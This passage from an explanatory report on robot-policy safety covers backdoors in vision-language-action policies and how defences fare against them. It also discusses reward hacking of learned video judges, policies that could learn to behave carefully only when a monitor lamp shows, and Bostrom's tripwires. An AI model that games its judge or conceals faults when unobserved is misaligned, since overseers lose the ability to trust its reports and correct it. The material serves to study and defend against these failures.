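2. It temporarily masks small groups of them, up to 16 of the image's 256 patches, and recalculates the score.
3. If masking a group brings the score back to normal, it fills in that region using the surrounding image, and the policy acts on the edited picture.
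4. If no small region works, it reports a problem so that the robot can stop.

In simulation, TrustVLA detected 3,989 of 4,000 rollouts containing a trigger and raised no false alarms in 4,000 harmless ones. When the trigger for the task-disrupting backdoor was present, the policy never succeeded without TrustVLA, but succeeded in 84% to 98% of rollouts with it, depending on the set of tasks. On the real arm, the trigger reduced success to one rollout in 30 on both the strawberry task and a block-stacking task. TrustVLA raised this to 15 in 30 on the strawberry task and 24 in 30 on block stacking.

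These results cover only backdoors that disrupt the task. TMT confirmed that TrustVLA detects such backdoors almost perfectly, but in its tests TrustVLA caught few redirected goals and almost no gripper openings on new tasks. This is consistent with the claims of Fu and colleagues, which cover only small visual triggers that TrustVLA can remove without damaging the task. The trigger for gripper opening included a word in the instruction, which no change to the image can remove. In the simulated redirection test, the trigger was also the object that the arm went to pick up.

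Other defences that edit the image have a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues cover suspicious areas in the background, and their arm then completed the sorting task in all five rollouts with the trigger present. They assume that the trigger isn't on the object being handled, so their method could miss a mark on the towel itself. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar defence, Bera, which reduced the success rate of attacks on OpenVLA from at least 90% to at most 7% in four real-robot tasks. Bera was less effective against a red bottle cap than against a checkerboard or a circular block, probably because a bottle cap looks natural in a scene where the robot is picking up a drink.

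Editing the image can also make a false alarm dangerous. If TrustVLA mistook a worker's hand for a trigger and painted over it, the policy would act as if the hand weren't there. A light curtain or force limit that doesn't use the edited image would still protect the worker.

### Removing the backdoor by retraining

More training on ordinary data may leave a backdoor intact. Zhang and colleagues tried three amounts of extra training on harmless demonstrations. After each, the attack still worked in three or four of five rollouts, and the arm never completed the task when the trigger was present. In Fu and colleagues' tests on two sets of simulated tasks, another backdoor fully survived such training. The policy succeeded in about 98% of rollouts without the trigger and in none of the 1,000 with it. This makes sense because harmless demonstrations never contain the trigger, so training on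 them does not directly teach the policy to respond to it differently.

Removing suspicious parts of the network can do more harm than the backdoor. In Fu and colleagues' only complete test of this method, the policy failed in all 500 harmless rollouts. Resetting the parts that had changed most from a clean original did less damage, but it barely affected one backdoor and only partly removed the other.

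*TMT* reports a more successful approach in which the backdoored policy corrects itself. The researchers run two copies of a simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without. A frozen copy of the policy, called the teacher, sees only the harmless scene, and its actions control the robot in both. A second copy, the student, learns to produce the teacher's actions from either view. With o for the harmless view, õ for the view with the trigger and u for the instruction, training minimises the average of:

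‖student(o, u) − teacher(o, u)‖² + ‖student(õ, u) − teacher(o, u)‖²

The first term preserves the policy's normal behaviour, and the second teaches it to ignore the trigger.

| Effect of the backdoor | Success with trigger, before | Success with trigger, after | Success without trigger, before | Success without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted task | 0% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
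| Redirected goal | 0.4% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Gripper opening | 0% | 95.5% | 94.0% | 94.4% |

The method needs no clean policy, but somebody has to know the trigger to put it in one of the scenes. An alarm could help by saving the images from the moment it sounded, so that an engineer could identify the mug as the trigger. Creating matching pairs would be harder in the laundry than in a simulator, because two real towels never crumple in exactly the same way. The results are preliminary, according to the researchers, and cover only triggers they already knew. If the policy had a second backdoor with an unknown trigger, this retraining would not directly target that response.

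## Behaviour that a system learns to conceal from its monitor

A planted backdoor needs an attacker, but a policy can also come to behave in ways its alarm misses without anyone intending it. Suppose the laundry arm folds some towels three centimetres off and the alarm stays quiet. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The error lies outside what the alarm measures, perhaps because the camera is too coarse to show it.
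- Training penalised the arm whenever the alarm sounded, and this kind of bad fold survived because it never set the alarm off.
- The policy has picked up information about the alarm itself, such as when it is running, and folds carelessly only when it is off.

All three cases produce the same log, with few or no alarms. An accidental blind spot stays about the same size as long as the policy and the laundry don't change, so staff can measure it by inspecting a sample of folds. If training rewards the policy for not setting off the alarm, the blind spot can grow with each round of training, which makes earlier measurements outdated. If the policy behaves differently when the alarm is running, even a new measurement is misleading if staff take it with the alarm on.

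Robot experiments have shown accidental blind spots in monitors. STAC, which compares successive action plans, missed 88% of failures when the task was to cover an object with a cloth. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes familiar-looking failures as the central limitation of scores taken from the policy itself.

### Filtering out the failures an alarm can see

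Some robots use an automatic judge to choose their own training data. RoboCat, an example in Wan and colleagues' survey, practises a new task and uses a judge to select which attempts to use for further training.

Suppose the laundry does the same with its alarm. Of 1,000 rollouts, 100 are bad. The alarm flags 90 of these and no others, and the engineer deletes those 90 before retraining.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
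|---|---|---|
| Good rollouts | 900 | 900 |
| Bad rollouts that the alarm catches | 90 | 0 |
| Bad rollouts that the alarm misses | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 910 |
| Share that are bad | 10% | 1.1% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 0% |

If the retrained policy reproduces this mix, its next 1,000 rollouts will contain about 11 bad ones, down from 100. That improvement is a good reason to filter, but the alarm will catch none of the 11. A manager who remembers the 90% detection rate would take the lack of alarms as evidence that almost nothing is going wrong.

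In practice, a retrained network may still make some of the mistakes that the alarm catches, because it doesn't copy its training data exactly. A real alarm also flags some good rollouts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the engineer would delete 45 of them, probably including rare ones such as the fold that starts at the far corner.

Filtering alone barely changes the number of undetected failures, from 10 to 11 per 1,000. They multiply only if something else in training makes them more likely. If training also rewards speed, and each round doubles the ratio of quick, skimped folds that the alarm misses to good folds, then after five rounds skimped folds make up 26% of the total without setting off the alarm. The doubling is invented, but rewarding speed while penalising alarms would tend to make skimped folds more common.

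Filtering by the alarm's score, or training against it, also undermines the conformal calibration behind the alarm's threshold because, Wan and colleagues argue, it breaks the exchangeability that the calibration depends on. They present this as a mathematical consequence and don't measure the size of the effect on robots. The effect probably differs between guarantees. If training lowers the scores of good folds too, false alarms become rarer and the bound on them may well still hold. A bound on missed failures is more likely to break, because the failures that remain are the ones with low scores. Continuous recalibration helps, but Wan and colleagues note that its guarantee holds only in the long run.

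### A policy trained to please a judge

Training can also use a judge's score directly as a reward, making highly scored attempts more likely. If the judge scores some failures highly, the policy can learn to produce them, which researchers call reward hacking.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Robometer, the video judge that Liu and colleagues turned into an alarm. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm while the upper drawer stood partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot did not do this but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 simulated attempts. Robometer received eight frames from each attempt and estimated the probability that the robot had succeeded.

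For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the policy on the simulator's own record of how far the correct drawer had opened. They also tried a second judge, RoboReward-8B, from *RoboReward* (2026). They then ran some of the policies on a real Franka arm, making 120 attempts for each table row that has a real-arm result.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
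|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not run | Not run |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with either judge as the reward made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. With the simulator's record as the reward, success rose and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed, so the judges were responsible for the extra failures. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the problem. The real-arm results are less precise. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and the simulator's record has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points.

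This is close to training a robot to avoid setting off an alarm, though Luo and colleagues did not use Robometer as one. A judge that gives a wrong-drawer failure nearly the same score as a success is unlikely to flag it, and training made such failures more common.

### How the judge passed its accuracy test

Robometer looked accurate on the original policy's attempts. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average, with λ for the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer:

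overall = λ · (success against wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) · (success against other failures)

Here λ is 17%, so the weighted average is roughly 0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91% = 85%. Most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise, so the average hides the judge's weakness on the rest.

The average scores also explain why training made wrong-drawer failures more common. A standard form of reward training penalises the policy for moving away from its original behaviour. If r is a rollout's score and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy changes the probability of each rollout as follows:

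new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

The symbol ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. The next table applies this to the drawer task with β = 0.5 and, for simplicity, gives every rollout the average score for its outcome.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | e^(r/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% |
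| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% |

Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if the judge does not prefer the wrong drawer to the right one. Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score exceeds the average over all the rollouts it can replace, which is 0.32 here. Under a weaker penalty, the highest scores matter most. If wrong-drawer failures receive those scores, the success rate can eventually fall, as it did in two runs of a simpler version of the experiment. The formula is only an approximation for the main experiments, because training also creates behaviour that the original policy never showed.

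Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict results before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The original policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so the two kinds of stack competed. Robometer, which supplied the reward, gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. The researchers predicted that training would cause problems when the decoy was in that position, and wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no problems in the other two arrangements, where wrong stacks disappeared and success rose to 88% and 84%.

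The rule predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. Applying it takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts by the original policy, compared with 5,040 attempts in a training run. But it covers only the kinds of failure the original policy already produces and somebody has thought to label. The laundry could use it to check for folded jackets, but not for a shortcut the arm hasn't discovered yet.

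When the check flags a judge, Luo and colleagues change the images it scores. After each simulated attempt, they return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting place and redraw the images. The original policy's wrong-drawer failures then averaged 0.19, below the 0.27 average for all its attempts, so the rule no longer predicts an increase in these failures. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts and succeeded in 18.3%. The method needs a simulator because nobody can put a real jacket back exactly as it lay.

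There is other evidence that learned judgements can improve robots. In their survey, Wan and colleagues report that RECAP, which trains a policy with a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going, roughly halved the failure rate on its hardest household tasks. They also report that little work has been done on how far a robot policy can train against a judge before the score stops reflecting how well the robot does the task, though their search ended before *CriticHack* appeared.

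### A policy that reacts to the alarm

Filtering and reward hacking can both occur when a policy contains no information about its monitor. The drawer policies chose their movements from current observations, and the formula accounts for their behaviour without the assumption that they represented Robometer.

A policy could learn from a simple cue when its monitor is running. Suppose the arm can see a green lamp that lights when the laundry's alarm is running. If training penalises careless folds only when the lamp is lit but always rewards speed, the policy earns the most reward by folding carefully when the lamp is lit and quickly when it is not. It can learn this by associating the green light with a penalty, without understanding alarms. A more capable system might work out from less obvious evidence what its monitor measures and when.

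The claim that robots can learn to conceal behaviour from their monitors is based on reasoning about how training works, and the experiments with learned judges did not test it. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that training pressure alone can produce concealment in language models, without any intention to conceal.

To tell a policy that reacts to its monitor from one shaped by past penalties, engineers can change only the signs that the monitor is running, such as an indicator lamp. A robot arm that uses the lamp will change its behaviour, while one that learned a single way to skimp on its task without triggering the alarm will keep skimping whether the lamp is on or off. If a policy's failures came to score exactly like its successes, even accumulating the scores over time with CUSUM would not reveal them.

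### Bostrom's tripwires

Bostrom wrote about tripwires for AI systems far more capable than today's robot policies. His tripwires are automatic tests, possibly run without the system's knowledge, that shut it down at signs of danger. Programmers can then study the recordings and make changes before restarting it. A chapter summary from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, lists three types. Behavioural tripwires detect attempts to break out of confinement, ability tripwires detect unexpected skills, and content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing. A limit on a robot's workspace resembles the behavioural type, and a probe of its activations resembles the content type.

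He favours tripwires for practical reasons. A reward or punishment works only if the system responds to it as intended, but a tripwire can stop a system that knows nothing about the consequences of triggering it. Setting one also makes developers write down how they expect the system to behave. He suggests adding "honeypots", temptations that a well-behaved system would ignore, such as a shutdown switch disguised as an internet socket.

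Bostrom's main reservation about tripwires is that nobody could be confident of devising one that a superintelligent system would not get round. He therefore sees them mainly as a temporary safeguard during development. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, adds that such limits seem only to stall the system, while a less careful developer's AI may overtake it. However, the notes acknowledge that a controlled system might still do useful work or help reach a more stable situation.

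After a tripwire shuts a system down, impatient developers may restart it unchanged, or alter it just enough to stop the tripwire from going off again. Bostrom says that the tripwire has then added no safety, even if it worked perfectly. This problem applies to ordinary robots as well.

To illustrate how much the response matters, suppose that 80% of the versions a team might build are unsafe, and that in one trial the tripwire stops 90% of unsafe versions and 5% of safe ones.

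- If the team replaces each stopped version with a genuinely new one, the first version to pass has a 30% chance of being unsafe. The tripwire has helped a lot.
- If the team keeps restarting the same unsafe version, and the trials are independent, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten.
- If the team patches whatever set off the tripwire until unsafe versions pass as often as safe ones, a version that passes still has an 80% chance of being unsafe.

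Repeated patching can select for a system that avoids the tripwire, just as deleting flagged rollouts leaves the failures that the alarm misses. Kevin Kelly, quoted in the reading-group notes, is more optimistic and expects people to keep correcting AI systems whose decisions they dislike, but this works only for mistakes people notice.

### Keeping an alarm out of training

The most direct protection is to reserve an alarm for checking and never let its output influence the policy. Wan and colleagues propose a panel of judges that the policy has never trained against. At each stage of training, the panel reviews the rollouts that the training judge passed, and the engineer reports what share it rejects. The engineer also compares the two gains in score:

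confirmed share = panel's gain / training judge's gain

If the training judge's average rises by 0.20 and the panel's by 0.05, the panel confirms a quarter of the improvement.

The panel fails if its members share the training judge's blind spot. *CriticHack* in effect includes a small test of this, because Robometer scored both the policies trained with RoboReward-8B and those trained with the simulator's record, and it was not used to train either.

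| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong drawer | Change in Robometer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points | +0.057 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | +0.062 |

If Robometer had been the panel's only member, it would have approved both sets of policies almost equally, although one set had mostly learned to open the wrong drawer. A panel therefore needs members that fail in different ways, preferably including one that doesn't judge from video.

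A reserved alarm also loses its independence with use. If engineers run it on ten versions of the policy and deploy the one with the fewest alarms, they favour versions whose faults the alarm misses as well as versions with fewer faults. It is safer to find the cause of each alarm and check the correction with a different test.

This protection matters for every learned alarm. Training could reduce plan disagreement by making the arm commit firmly to a bad plan, or move the activations a probe reads into the normal range without improving the fold. A fixed force limit does not need it, because an arm that learns to stay just below a limit that is safe for people has learned what the engineer wanted.

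### Sensors that the policy does not share

An alarm with its own sensor can detect things that the policy's sensors miss. Novelty scores and video judges can use a separate camera, and a limit checker can have its own force sensor. Alarms that compare action plans or read activations can't be independent in this way, because the policy produces the signals they use. To detect a fold that is three centimetres off, a laundry could photograph each finished towel from above against a printed grid.

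A separate sensor doesn't protect an alarm whose output enters the reward. If the arm is penalised for each bad grid photograph, the penalties train it to make folds that pass, even if it never sees the photographs. The laundry needs to keep the sensor out of the policy's input, which makes it harder for the policy to react to the alarm during a rollout, and to keep the alarm out of the reward, which prevents training from optimising the policy against it.

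### Tests without notice

Random inspection of ordinary work can reveal failures that no alarm catches. In the filtering example, 1.1% of folds were bad after retraining, and none of the bad ones set off the alarm. Staff who inspected only flagged towels would miss them all. Inspecting about 270 towels chosen at random would give staff a 95% chance of finding at least one bad fold, and the arm folds that many in less than a day.

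This check works for any type of alarm, because it compares the alarm with the finished towel. If staff choose which towels to check after the arm has finished, the check is also hard for a policy to detect in advance. A staged test is easier to recognise. If a jacket lies on the table only during tests, and the tests take place under bright inspection lights, a policy could learn to be careful with jackets only under bright lights.

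Staff can test whether a policy reacts to its monitor by varying the signs that it is being supervised. In the lamp example, they could switch off the green lamp for a randomly chosen half of the folds while the alarm keeps recording. If the policy made 4 bad folds in 400 with the lamp lit and 20 in 400 with it dark, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Equal rates would suggest that the policy isn't responding to the lamp, but it might be responding to another cue, such as a supervisor standing nearby. Neither test belongs in the training data, because the policy could learn to recognise it there.

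Random inspection cannot undo harm, so it is much better suited to behaviour that spoils towels than to behaviour that injures people. To protect people, the laundry still needs physical limits on speed, force and reach. These limits would hold even for an arm that had learned to recognise every inspection, but they would not stop it from opening the wrong drawer while staying within them.
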